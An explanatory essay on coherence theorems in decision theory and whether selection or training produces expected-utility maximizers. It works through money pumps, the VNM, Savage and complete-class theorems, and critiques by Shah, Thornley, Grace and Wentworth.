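# Coherence theorems and whether selection produces expected-utility maximizers

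## What the theorems say and what selection would have to add

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and ranks options by their expected utility, which is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. An *expected-utility maximizer* is a system whose choices can be described as picking the option with the highest expected utility for some fixed set of utilities, whether or not the system calculates them. Economists and statisticians rely on the theory, and many researchers who try to predict how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will behave use it as their default model of a capable agent.

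The usual defence of that default appeals to *coherence theorems*, which people cite for the claim that any system that avoids needless losses must act like an expected-utility maximizer. The precise term for a needless loss is a *dominated strategy*, which is worse than some available alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about and better in none. It is disputed whether any theorem proves this claim, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley denied that any does in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023).

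In *Selection Theorems* (2021), John Wentworth used these results for a different purpose. He defines a *selection theorem* as a result about what kind of agent a selection process (evolution, a market, machine-learning training) will favour in a broad class of environments. If wasteful strategies lose out to better ones, such processes should in the long run produce expected-utility maximizers, and the coherence theorems would then help to predict which agents come to exist. Whether the theorems can be used this way is an open problem, and much depends on what each one assumes.

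### The informal argument

The best-known informal case is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which starts from circular preferences. An agent might prefer an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and be willing to pay a cent for any swap it likes. Starting with a cherry, it pays a cent for the banana, another for the apple, and a third to get a cherry again. It now has what it started with, minus three cents. A *money pump* is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it worse off by its own standards.

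Yudkowsky tells the story with pizza toppings. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, gives the academic treatment and opens with a university dean in 1955 who takes a $20 bribe to exchange one job contract for another that the candidate likes better. In every version, no scores fit the preferences. With the fruits, the apple would have to score above the banana, the banana above the cherry, and the cherry above the apple. Any of the six strict orderings of the three fruits stops the pump, and the argument gives no reason to pick one ordering over another.

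A second example extends the argument from orderings to quantities. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than if she hadn't traded. Alice paid four apples for each orange she bought and got two or three for each she sold, so no single exchange rate fits her trades. Yudkowsky claims that whenever no consistent set of relative values fits an agent's trades, the agent could have rearranged them to end with more of at least one good and no less of any other. Once consistent rates exist between every pair of goods, the values of all the goods can be expressed in a common unit, which is utility.

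In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes the essay's demonstrations as "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". The page *Coherence theorems* on Arbital, the online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote the essay, is similarly tentative, saying the pizza case suggests that "we might be able to prove some kind of theorem" linking incoherent behaviour to dominated strategies. Abram Demski's *Complete Class* (2018) points out that the pump also assumes the agent will not notice what is happening to it and does not consider the cost of going in circles when it decides.

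### Preferences over lotteries

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (VNM) proved the most familiar of the formal results in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over *lotteries*, options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
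- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z", for every lottery Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is strictly better than Y, and some other mixture of them is strictly worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function *u*. The preferences determine *u* except for its scale and zero point, so doubling every utility or adding a million to each changes no choice.

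Thornley emphasizes that trades, losses and exploitation appear in neither the axioms nor the conclusion. The axioms and the conclusion imply each other, so anyone who accepts the axioms has already accepted expected utility. Anyone arguing from losses must show separately, for each axiom, that an agent that violates it can lose something and get nothing in return. The fruit circle is such an argument for part of transitivity.

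Independence needs its own argument. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) observes that without it an agent can still rank all its options and choose consistently, but need not weight outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Yudkowsky defends the axiom with an adapted version of the Allais paradox, a famous experiment on human choice. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, and most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. With the utility of nothing set at zero, the first preference requires *u*($1m) > 0.9 *u*($5m). The second requires 0.45 *u*($5m) > 0.5 *u*($1m), which, once doubled, is the first inequality reversed.

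Yudkowsky turns the clash into a loss by adding a switch and a coin. The switch starts at "$1 million". The player gets nothing on heads and whatever the switch shows on tails, either the sure million or the 90% gamble. Before the toss, the player is choosing between the 50% and 45% chances, and pays a cent to move the switch to the gamble. If the coin lands tails, the player is choosing between the sure million and the gamble, and pays another cent to move the switch back. The player would have saved money by leaving the switch alone, whichever way the coin landed. This is a dominated strategy, though only for a player who makes a fresh decision at each step. A player who foresaw the second payment could decline to make the first, or could resolve in advance to leave the switch on the gamble.

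### Betting on beliefs

The lotteries in the VNM theorem have given probabilities, whereas Dutch-book arguments try to show why an agent's degrees of belief, or credences, should behave like probabilities. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't, and treats a credence as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A bookmaker sells this person both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one pays out, so the person loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If the credences are both 0.4, the bookmaker instead buys both tickets from the person for 80 cents and collects $1. The person avoids a sure loss from these trades only if the two credences sum to exactly 1.

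The same method yields the rule for conditional probability. In Yudkowsky's example, recast here in terms of weather, a bettor prices rain at 0.6, thunder given rain at 0.7 (refunded if it stays dry), and rain with thunder at 0.2, though the first two prices imply that the third should be 0.42. A bookmaker sells the bettor ten tickets of each of the first two kinds, for $6 and $7, and buys ten of the third for $2, with each ticket paying $1 if it wins. If it stays dry, the bookmaker refunds the $7 and is $4 ahead. If it rains without thunder, the bookmaker pays out $10 and makes $1. If it rains with thunder, the bookmaker pays out $20, collects $10 on the third kind of ticket, and again makes $1.

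The Dutch book argument constrains an agent's beliefs but not its preferences, so an agent with coherent credences could still have circular preferences over fruit, or no settled preferences about fruit at all. The argument also equates a credence with a willingness to buy and sell a bet at one price, and Demski objects that belief is not literally the same thing as willingness to bet.

Leonard Savage's theorem derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences alone, but its axioms, like VNM's, include completeness. Recent work has also shown that obeying Savage's axioms does not guarantee that an agent avoids dominated options. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) and a related conference paper, *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026), use the fact that the framework allows an event of positive probability to be divided into infinitely many pieces of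 probability zero. If an act is improved on every piece, by gains in utility that shrink toward zero across the pieces, the new act is better throughout the event. But the two acts have the same expected utility, so an agent that obeys Savage's axioms may be indifferent between them.

### The complete-class theorem

Yudkowsky calls a theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald "the real argument" for expected utility, and it is the one that concerns domination. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) developed the general theory, and Wald and Wolfowitz's *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (1951) treated the case with finitely many possibilities and decisions.

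The finite version starts with a list of states the world might be in, a list of actions, and a payoff for every combination of the two. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action for every situation it may meet, and policies may randomize. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A *prior* assigns a probability to each state. The theorem is that a policy is undominated exactly when it has the highest expected payoff under some prior that gives every state a positive probability.

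Two states and three actions are enough to see it work.

| Policy | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin between A and B | 2 | 2 |

Tossing a coin between A and B dominates C, because its expected payoff is 2 in each state and C pays only 1. Neither A nor B dominates C alone, since each pays less than C in one of the states. C is also not the best choice under any prior. If state 1 has probability *p*, the expected payoffs are 4*p* for A, 4(1 − *p*) for B and 1 for C, so C would be best only if *p* were both at most 1/4 and at least 3/4, which is impossible. If C paid 3 in each state, no mixture of A and B would dominate it, and it would be the best choice for every *p* from 1/4 to 3/4.

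Demski sets out the general proof, which is geometric. Each policy is represented by a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in the different states. Because policies can randomize, the available points form a convex set, with no dents or holes. If a policy is undominated, none of the points that would improve on it are in the available set, and a flat boundary separates the two groups. The slope of the boundary gives the relative weights of the states, and these weights, scaled to sum to 1, are the prior. In the example, the boundary is the line from A to B, and the prior is one half for each state.

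The theorem links avoiding domination to maximizing expected utility, but it takes the payoffs as given. Putting a number in every cell of the table assumes that the agent already ranks any two outcomes within a state, and gambles over them too. Demski shows how to assume less, by starting with a preference ordering in each state and applying the VNM theorem state by state to derive the numbers. Demski also sketches a way to do without independence and continuity. These approaches still assume the ordering, so the theorem cannot serve as an argument for completeness within each state.

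The prior that makes an undominated option optimal may match neither the agent's beliefs nor the frequencies in the world. Suppose state 1 occurs 99 times in 100. B then averages 0.04 and A averages 3.96, yet B is still undominated, because no other option pays 4 in state 2, and so some prior makes it optimal. A selection process that added up winnings over many rounds would quickly eliminate B, but this would follow from its scoring rule and not from Wald's theorem.

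### From dominated to selected against

Wentworth organizes the search for selection theorems around an agent's "type signature", a term borrowed from programming. A function's type signature specifies the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it returns, so "add 1" and "multiply by 2" have the same one. For agents, Wentworth divides the idea into three parts. *Representation* is the high-level structure that describes the agent, such as a utility function. *Interfaces* are what passes between the components of that structure, and between them and the environment. *Embedding* is how the abstract description relates to the physical or computational system that implements it.

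Wentworth illustrates this with coherence theorems, where the representation is a utility function and a probability distribution. Both take "bet outcomes" as inputs, and the environment fixes in advance what those outcomes are. Observations update the distribution, and the agent's actions maximize expected utility under it. The embedding is thin because the agent interacts with the world only through the bets, and the mathematical description has to match only its behaviour. A selection theorem typically assumes part of the signature and derives the rest, and here the bets are assumed and expected-utility maximization is derived.

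*Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), a plain-language guide to the program, describes an engineer testing two robots that mop and polish floors. The first rates an unpolished room as cleaner with polish and a polished room as cleaner without it, so it applies and removes polish forever. The second finishes the room and moves on. The engineer keeps only the second design, and after enough rounds of such selection the surviving robots have steadier goals. A passage in *Consequentialists* makes the same argument about training. An agent trades five apples on Monday for something it exchanges for two oranges on Tuesday, then trades the oranges for four apples, ending up one apple short. An "outer optimizer" that trains this habit out of the agent makes the agent's parts locally coherent, which imperfectly approximates having a utility function.

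No coherence theorem contains this last step. Where a theorem applies, it shows only that a better strategy exists. Wentworth adds that one would expect selection to produce the better strategy, other things being equal, and elsewhere names two conditions, that the space of strategies is rich enough and that the process can find the dominating one. The table above shows why both matter. If the competing agents can play A, B or C but cannot randomize, no available strategy dominates C, even though C is not the best choice under any prior. If they can randomize, the process still has to find the coin toss. An engineer might think of it quickly, but a process that only makes small changes to existing designs might never reach it if the intermediate designs do badly.

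A loss to the agent may also have no effect on selection. Alice is three apples worse off by her own standards, but this matters for selection only if apples, or something she could trade them for, influence who survives.

### Assumptions under the surface

Wentworth acknowledges that, for real-world agents, "neither the assumptions nor the type signature" of the existing theorems "are quite the right form". Apart from the bets themselves, Wentworth lists three assumptions that tend to go unstated: a resource resembling money, an agent with no internal state, and something to do with agents that predict themselves.

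The resource lets an observer infer preferences from behaviour, since an agent that spends some of it to move from Y to X shows that it prefers X. This inference assumes that the agent does not value the resource itself, as in an example from Yudkowsky's essay. A hospital administrator named Robert has a fixed budget and, by stipulation, cares only about saving as many lives as possible, not about money. Leaving aside options too large or lumpy for the budget, he must spend as if each life had a consistent dollar price, or else reallocating the same money would save more people. If he enjoyed spending money on some things more than others, uneven prices might be what he wanted. The resource is easy to identify in a hospital's accounts but harder to identify elsewhere. *Understanding Selection Theorems* notes that reproductive fitness is a useful label for living things but not a physical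 quantity, and argues that a satisfactory theorem would derive its resource instead of presupposing one.

An agent has internal state here when its preferences depend on what has already happened to it, as human preferences do. Two such agents may choose differently when facing the same bet because they have different histories. Rohin Shah, a machine-learning researcher, suggested in the comments that training procedures probably select against wasting resources and so might produce expected-utility maximizers. Wentworth replied that agents produced by machine learning, such as those trained by trial and error on games, often have internal state too.

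Wentworth leaves the third assumption vague, but one kind of case shows the difficulty. The complete-class theorem requires a table that gives a payoff for each pair of state and action. No such table exists in some environments, because the payoff also depends on how likely the agent was to act as it did, perhaps because someone predicted the action. Linda Linsefors, another commenter on *Selection Theorems*, described a paper written with Caspar Oesterheld and others on how standard learning algorithms behave in such environments. Wentworth welcomed it as a selection theorem.

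Wentworth still considers the inference from "evolution selects for undominated agents" to "evolution selects for expected-utility maximizers" valid. On this account, humans lack utility functions because the theorems' hidden assumptions are false of humans, and better theorems should repair the argument. That hope is reasonable, but progress has been slow. Thomas Kwa, commenting about two years after the post, had seen little research on selection theorems since then.

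Any particular case, whether a robot, a trader or a trained network, can be checked against four questions.

1. What does the selection process score? It may be wealth, offspring or performance on a training task, and the agent's own preferences need not be any of these. The Kelly criterion, a result about bettors who stake their accumulated wealth again and again, is unusual in making the score explicit.
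2. What counts as an outcome? It could be a *world state*, how things are at one moment, or a *history*, the whole sequence of observations and actions. If histories count, an agent may simply like going round the fruit circle, and its three cents have bought something. Shah's best-known objection to coherence arguments starts here.
3. Does the system rank every pair of options? VNM and Savage assume that it does, and Wald's payoffs build the ranking in. Thornley's objection concerns agents that do not.
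4. Can the process find the better strategy? The dominating strategy has to be among those the system could adopt, and the process has to reach it by whatever changes it is able to make.

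## A robot that twitches at random: Rohin Shah's critique

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah used the example of a robot that twitches at random, which does not seem to want anything, to show how little follows from calling a system an expected-utility maximizer. Shah was answering the argument that we should not expect to spot mistakes in an AI much smarter than us, so it will look to us like an expected-utility maximizer, and expected-utility maximizers are dangerous. Shah grants that it will look like one but denies that it must therefore be dangerous. The objection also matters for selection, because if every possible system maximizes some utility function, a proof that selection favours maximizers gives no information about which systems will survive.

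### Every policy maximizes something

For any policy, Shah defines a utility function *U*(*h*, *a*) that equals 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every time step, which is the most it could get, so the policy maximizes *U*.

Suppose the robot acts twice, twitching left (L) or right (R) each time. It needs an instruction for three histories: the empty one at the start, a first twitch to the left, and a first twitch to the right. Someone tosses a coin for each and writes down the results, which are R at the start, L after a first R, and L after a first L. *U* then gives the four possible sequences these scores:

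| Sequence | First twitch | Second twitch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, then L | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| R, then R | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| L, then L | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L, then R | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot twitches right and then left, the sequence with the highest total. The three coins could have landed in eight ways, giving eight policies, and the same method produces a utility function for each. A robot that tosses its coins again on every run also maximizes a utility function, one that gives all four sequences the same score.

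The recipe can fail when the robot's actions affect how long it lasts. If the policy's next twitch would send the robot off a ledge, following the policy earns one more point and then nothing. The robot could score higher by skipping that twitch and collecting a point at every later step. A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction suggested a fix in a comment, which is to make every step after the first departure from the policy worth 0.

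None of this contradicts the VNM theorem. Most of its axioms concern lotteries, which a robot with a fixed policy in a world without chance never faces. The rest require only a consistent ranking of outcomes, and an observer who sees one history can always rank it first. Shah later described the theorem as a way to shorten the description of an agent's choices. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, so a full list of choices has 45 entries, while a ranking has ten. Adding lotteries makes the number of options infinite. The theorem shows that ten numbers are still enough to describe the choices, but it does not restrict what those numbers are.

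### What follows about goals

Shah uses "goal-directed" informally, for behaviour that aims at particular future outcomes. The twitching robot is not goal-directed in this sense, and neither is an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A. Yet both maximize some utility function, so being able to describe a system as a maximizer is no evidence that it has goals.

Shah thinks an intelligent system could in principle be like this, because it might contain an accurate model of the world that plays no part in choosing its actions. Shah agrees that nobody would build one, but that is a fact about builders and does not follow from the theorems. The co-author who repaired the construction argued on physical grounds that a robot that twitches left or right a hundred times would need about 10³⁰ instructions to cover every history, far too many to store. Shah replied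 that a robot with its motors wired to a random number generator does not need to store any.

Shah's critique leaves open whether AI systems will have goals. In later comments, Shah called goal-directed AI likely, and more likely than in 2018, because of progress in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error. Shah also expects any system with an explicit utility function to have goals, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple, and simple functions tend to describe goals. The twitching robot's *U* is not simple, since it is as long as the robot's whole list of instructions.

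In one comment, Shah considers a universe without chance, which an AI can predict perfectly. A dangerous AI would presumably be just as dangerous there, yet the VNM theorem would require only that the AI's preferences not go in circles. It is hard to see how anyone could infer a threat to humanity from that without assuming something about what the AI prefers.

### States and histories

Whether the theorems exclude any behaviour depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories, the circular fruit trader may simply prefer histories in which it trades in a circle. If the outcome is the fruit and money it holds at the end, and it prefers more money to less, refusing every swap dominates its strategy. The preference for money is essential, because a trader that wanted to get rid of its cents would have done well.

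The narrower definition of outcomes can also make sensible behaviour look irrational. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly back. If only location and bank balance count, the airline has run a money pump, but the traveller wanted to spend some time in Paris. Shah argues more generally that utility functions over momentary states leave out some of what people care about, and that the theorems give no reason to expect an AI to have such a function.

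The choice of outcomes also affects which goals are typical. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, assigned random rewards to states and proved that, for agents that give enough weight to the future, most of the resulting reward functions favour keeping many final states within reach. Reward functions that favour twitching are unusual. If each whole history gets its own random score instead, each of the four sequences in the table above has a one in four chance of being the best, so twitching right then left is as typical as any other sequence.

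### Two objections from sympathetic critics

Few critics dispute the construction. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) calls Shah's argument technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, also accepted the argument, but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed what Shah was refuting. Kosoy read Yudkowsky as claiming only that an agent must maximize expected utility if it has goals, which makes the theory the right model for such agents. Shah agrees that the theorems describe how an agent with goals should think, but says that many readers of Yudkowsky's talks and essays came away with the unconditional version. Kosoy added that even the conditional claim is empty without further restrictions on the utility function, and took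 this as a reason to look for better assumptions.

The two disagreed more about planning. Kosoy considers making sophisticated long-term plans goal-directed almost by definition. Shah gave Google Maps as an example of a system that plans without pursuing a goal. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works within a model its makers gave it, whereas a system that builds its own model of the world will learn, for example, that resources are useful for almost any purpose. But a system could have this fact in its model without acting on it, just as Shah's robot has a model of the world that it doesn't use.

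Wentworth thought the slogan that all behaviour maximizes expected utility was badly misleading. In Wentworth's view, a coherence theorem starts from a notion of resources and outcomes and derives a notion of expected utility from it. Every system counts as maximizing expected utility only if the notion of outcomes is trivial, as it is when outcomes are whole histories. Real systems often suggest a better notion of outcomes. An *E. coli* bacterium, for example, has limited resources for swimming to find food, and Wentworth expected coherence theorems to yield substantive predictions about how it swims. If those predictions failed, the failure would be evidence about the bacterium or the selection pressures on it, and might point to a better theorem.

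Shah agreed with nearly all of this. For a particular system, the limited resource is often obvious, and the theorems then rule out some behavior. But Shah rejects arguments that use no facts about the system except its intelligence. Wentworth concluded that they basically agreed.

For selection, though, the outcomes have to be the ones that the process scores. The engineer with the floor-cleaning robots would discard a twitching one at once because it leaves the floor dirty, even though it perfectly maximizes its own utility function.

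### Two results about final states

In 2024 Wentworth published two posts on goals that concern only how things end up. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, written with David Lorell, describes a world in which the current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state, and only the final state has any value. The theorem is that some policies are optimal only under the trivial assignment that values all final states equally.

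Suppose an agent holds an apple, a banana or a cherry, can swap it for either of the others for free at every step, and always keeps what it has. If it starts with the apple, it ends with the apple even though it could have ended with any fruit, so if its policy is optimal, no fruit is worth more than an apple. The same reasoning applies to the banana and the cherry, so all three must have the same value. By this standard, an agent that never trades is incoherent, although nobody could take any money from it.

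The general proof relies on conflicts between choices. Suppose that at some time step the agent could move to state A or state B from either of two positions, and its policy picks A from one and B from the other. If the policy is optimal, the final states it reaches from A and B must have equal value. These equalities form chains, because if X must equal Y and Y must equal Z, then X must equal Z. A policy fails the test exactly when the chains connect all the final states.

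The result depends on valuing only what happens at the end. If every step can carry a reward, one can reward whatever the policy does heavily enough to outweigh the future, much as Shah does, so every policy passes.

Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* considers agents that store an estimate of how good each situation is. In the main example, a player has ten turns to change a whole number between 0 and 99, and only the final number earns points. Each turn, the player chooses one of four operations, which would change 23, for example, to 23, 25, 22 or 70. In a correct table of estimates, the value of 23 at time 5 equals the highest value among those four numbers at time 6. This condition, a Bellman equation, is the same whichever final numbers earn points, so an observer can check it without knowing the player's goal.

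Wentworth infers that a player whose table violates the condition does not maximize any utility function over final numbers. This inference is slightly too strong, because adding 5 to every value at time 6 violates the condition without changing any choices. Wentworth then considers only the choices, without the table. An agent that trades in a circle, as in the fruit example, can be optimal only if everything in the circle is worth the same.

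Shah's difficulty returns if each state includes a record of its history. Different routes then never lead to the same state, so no two choices can conflict and every policy counts as coherent. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* made a similar point about environments in which paths never rejoin. Both posts also leave out uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell warn that their proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in, and the theorem does not derive probabilities.

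Within these limits, the toy theorem does bear on selection. Suppose a process scores systems by their final states and does not score all final states equally. Then a policy that fails the test does worse than the best available policy from at least one starting point. This loss affects selection only if systems actually encounter that starting point. The result is modest, but it connects a pattern in behaviour to a disadvantage under every scoring rule of this kind, which is roughly what a selection theorem needs to do.

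The restriction to final states still needs a defence. One reader of the toy theorem asked why we should expect a superintelligent system's goals to come from this class. Another commenter pointed out that people care about both final states and how they reach them. For example, someone may want to get out of debt eventually and also want to act honourably along the way.

### A force toward coherence

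Grace replies to Shah that even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it may make some behaviour more likely. Grace lists three ways this could happen: incoherent agents may have reason to reform their own preferences, designers may have reason to make agents coherent or a selection procedure may favour coherent ones, and coherent agents may have an advantage when competing with incoherent ones.

Most of Grace's argument concerns self-reform and relies on the difference between looking coherent and being coherent. Grace names the twitching creature Alex and supposes that it has real but conflicting internal preferences. An observer can still invent a utility function that fits the twitches, but if Alex can notice the conflict and correct it, its behaviour will change. In a more realistic example, an assistant program agrees to a gym membership for $5 a week, then to a better one for $7 that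 adds morning classes, then to a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the classes it paid extra for. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence, but if it wanted its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change.

Grace also expects such reforms to make agents more goal-directed. An agent that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is likely to settle on about twelve, and unlikely to develop a taste for one particular sequence of trades. It then behaves much as it did before but wastes less. Grace cautions that nobody knows how strong the force toward coherence is, and that humans are still incoherent on the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution.

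The important routes for selection are production and competition, which Grace expects to work similarly but says are not yet thought through. They differ from reform in at least one way. An agent can reform because of an inner conflict, but a process that scores only behaviour will treat two agents that behave identically the same way, whatever their preferences. Under that kind of selection, Alex's inner conflict matters only if it affects what Alex does.

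Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in a comment on Grace's post that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to have coherent preferences inside it. Grace tries to define a preference in a footnote, but her definition relies on behaviour, so Shah's construction applies to it too. Ngo compared expected utility to health points in a video game, which a character loses when it takes damage and without which it dies. He argued that health points are related to health, and that one could prove theorems about them, but that they are not a well-defined property of a human body. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theory of health points that helped doctors decide whom to treat first would be a great advance. Ngo agreed, but said he would not want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximizing its health points.

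Shah replied that Grace's argument works if an agent cares about fairly simple things, but that this assumes from the start that the agent has goals. Grace then distinguished weak goals, meaning some drive toward something at least some of the time, from strong goals, meaning the consistent and effective pursuit of outcomes. They agreed that coherence could push an agent from weak goals to strong ones, by an unknown amount, and that it probably does not affect a system with no goals. Shah regards the step from being intelligent to having weak goals as the poorly supported one. Grace wrote up the position for AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), and Shah approved the summary.

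### Training on outcomes

In a recent thread under Shah's post, Yudkowsky argued that Shah ignores how the argument works in practice. Reinforcement learning usually scores strategies by their later outcomes. A strategy that goes in circles and wastes resources scores worse, so training removes it, along with any preference for histories that contain such circles. Evolution removes such strategies from organisms too, which is why most animals behave in daily life as if they had ranked desires.

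Another commenter replied that this is a good argument and supplies the premise Shah had found missing. The full case is that outcomes matter to the agent, and that a highly capable agent to which outcomes matter will behave dangerously. Training on outcomes is a reason to believe the first claim. The commenter found it persuasive and expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but no theorem guarantees that they will.

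Training of this kind penalizes only behavior that lowers the grade. If each swap of fruit costs a cent and the grade depends on the money left at the end, training will tend to remove circular trading. But if swaps are free and there is time to spare, an agent can trade in circles repeatedly, finish with the right fruit and still get full marks.

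## An agent that cannot rank two options: Elliott Thornley's critique

Thornley's critique concerns agents that, unlike Shah's twitching robot, have no complete ranking of outcomes. *There are no coherence theorems* sets out an argument that many writers on AI risk have used. Its first premise is that certain theorems show that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless they can be represented as expected-utility maximizers. Its second is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies. The argument concludes that these agents will act like expected-utility maximizers. Thornley replies that none of the cited theorems shows what the first premise claims.

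The VNM and Savage theorems, and a similar one by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, are not about losses. Dutch-book arguments and Cox's theorem concern only beliefs. Cox's theorem derives probabilities from conditions on degrees of belief. The complete-class theorem assumes a ranking of outcomes.

Thornley thinks the mistaken claim probably began with Stephen Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), in which Omohundro tries to derive the VNM theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooks completeness and assumes that preferences without circles must form a full ranking. A relation can lack circles and still leave some pairs unranked. For example, "is an ancestor of" is transitive and never goes in a circle, yet neither of two sisters is the other's ancestor. Omohundro also ignores continuity. For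 choices under risk, he simplifies a 1987 argument by Jerry Green, but Green had assumed every VNM axiom except independence.

### Gaps and indifference

Thornley argues that having to choose between options does not guarantee that an agent's preferences are complete, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills is indifferent, so adding an eleventh bill to either pot would make them prefer that pot. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg might not give them one. A *preferential gap* is a lack of preference that persists when one of the options becomes slightly better or worse. Completeness rules out these gaps. An agent with a gap can still pick an option, perhaps by tossing a coin, without being indifferent.

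Gustafsson points out that the distinction would not matter in practice without this difference in how agents respond to small changes. Relabelling all of an agent's indifferences as gaps, while changing nothing else, would not make the agent easier to exploit.

The dollar test reveals incomplete preferences only if the agent meets certain conditions of rationality. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out these conditions for the test and two close variants. An agent might instead be indifferent between the album and the egg, and between the album and the egg plus a dollar, but prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone. Its preferences would then be complete but not transitive.

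### A loss that nothing forces

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against gaps in 1997. Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg minus a dollar A-minus. The agent prefers A to A-minus and has a gap between B and each of them. It can take A now or go on to choose between B and A-minus. It knows all this from the start.

Since the agent does not prefer A to B, it may pass up A. Since it does not prefer B to A-minus, it may then take A-minus. It has then paid a dollar for an egg that it could have had for free, which is a dominated strategy. But its preferences do not force it to do this, because it could have taken A at the start or B at the end without acting against any of them. An exploiter who set this up might only end up swapping an album for an egg, without gaining the dollar.

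Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one already turned down. An agent that has passed up A will then take B rather than A-minus, because A-minus is worse than A. Thornley argues that this policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against its preferences.

The proof that the policy never conflicts with the agent's preferences is by contradiction. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces B and C. It foresaw this choice, so it would not have turned down A if both B and C were strictly worse. Say B is strictly worse than A, so the policy requires C. This would conflict with the agent's preferences only if C were strictly worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be strictly worse than A, and the agent would not have turned down A. The same reasoning covers larger trees.

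The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can work backward from its later choices to its earlier ones. Thornley says that if the agent lacks this knowledge or foresight, its losses may be due to that lack and not to its preferences. Transitivity is needed because of cases like one a commenter described, in which an agent strictly prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. The agent turns down A for C and is then offered an upgrade from C to B for a penny. The policy forbids the upgrade because B is worse than A, which the agent turned down, even though the agent prefers B to C. Without the policy, the agent would pay a penny for B and another for A, ending up two cents poorer than if it had taken A at the start.

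### Sunk costs and precautions

Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind. He argues that once the agent has passed up A, it can no longer get A, and nothing about the remaining choice gives it a reason to avoid A-minus. He relies on *decision-tree separability*, the principle that only what an agent can still reach should affect what it is rational to choose. Gustafsson calls Thornley's remedy a known form of resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan when one would otherwise have no reason to. He adds that avoiding money pumps cannot by itself justify the policy, since an agent can also avoid them by having complete preferences.

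Given separability, Gustafsson can build a pump that does force the agent to pay. The agent has the egg and will receive up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the game. The first is to keep the egg and pay a dollar, the second is to keep it and pay two dollars, the third is to swap it for the album, and the fourth is to swap it for the album minus a dollar. If the agent refuses all four, it keeps the egg for free. It might accept or refuse the fourth offer, because it has a gap between the egg and the album minus a dollar. Refusing the third offer therefore risks getting the worse album and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to the album, so it should take the album as a precaution. This means that at the second offer the agent is in effect choosing between the egg minus two dollars and the album, and again it might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks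 losing two dollars and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to losing one, so it pays a dollar to keep the egg.

An agent with Thornley's policy avoids the loss at the last step. It has already turned down the album, so it will not take the album minus a dollar, and it has no loss to guard against at the third offer.

Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, and the objection about sunk costs has some force there. But when selection removes agents because they lose money, their reasons for avoiding the loss don't affect whether they survive. An agent that avoids it by remembering what it turned down does as well as one that avoids it by having complete preferences. Gustafsson's remark that completeness also protects the agent therefore doesn't favour completeness here.

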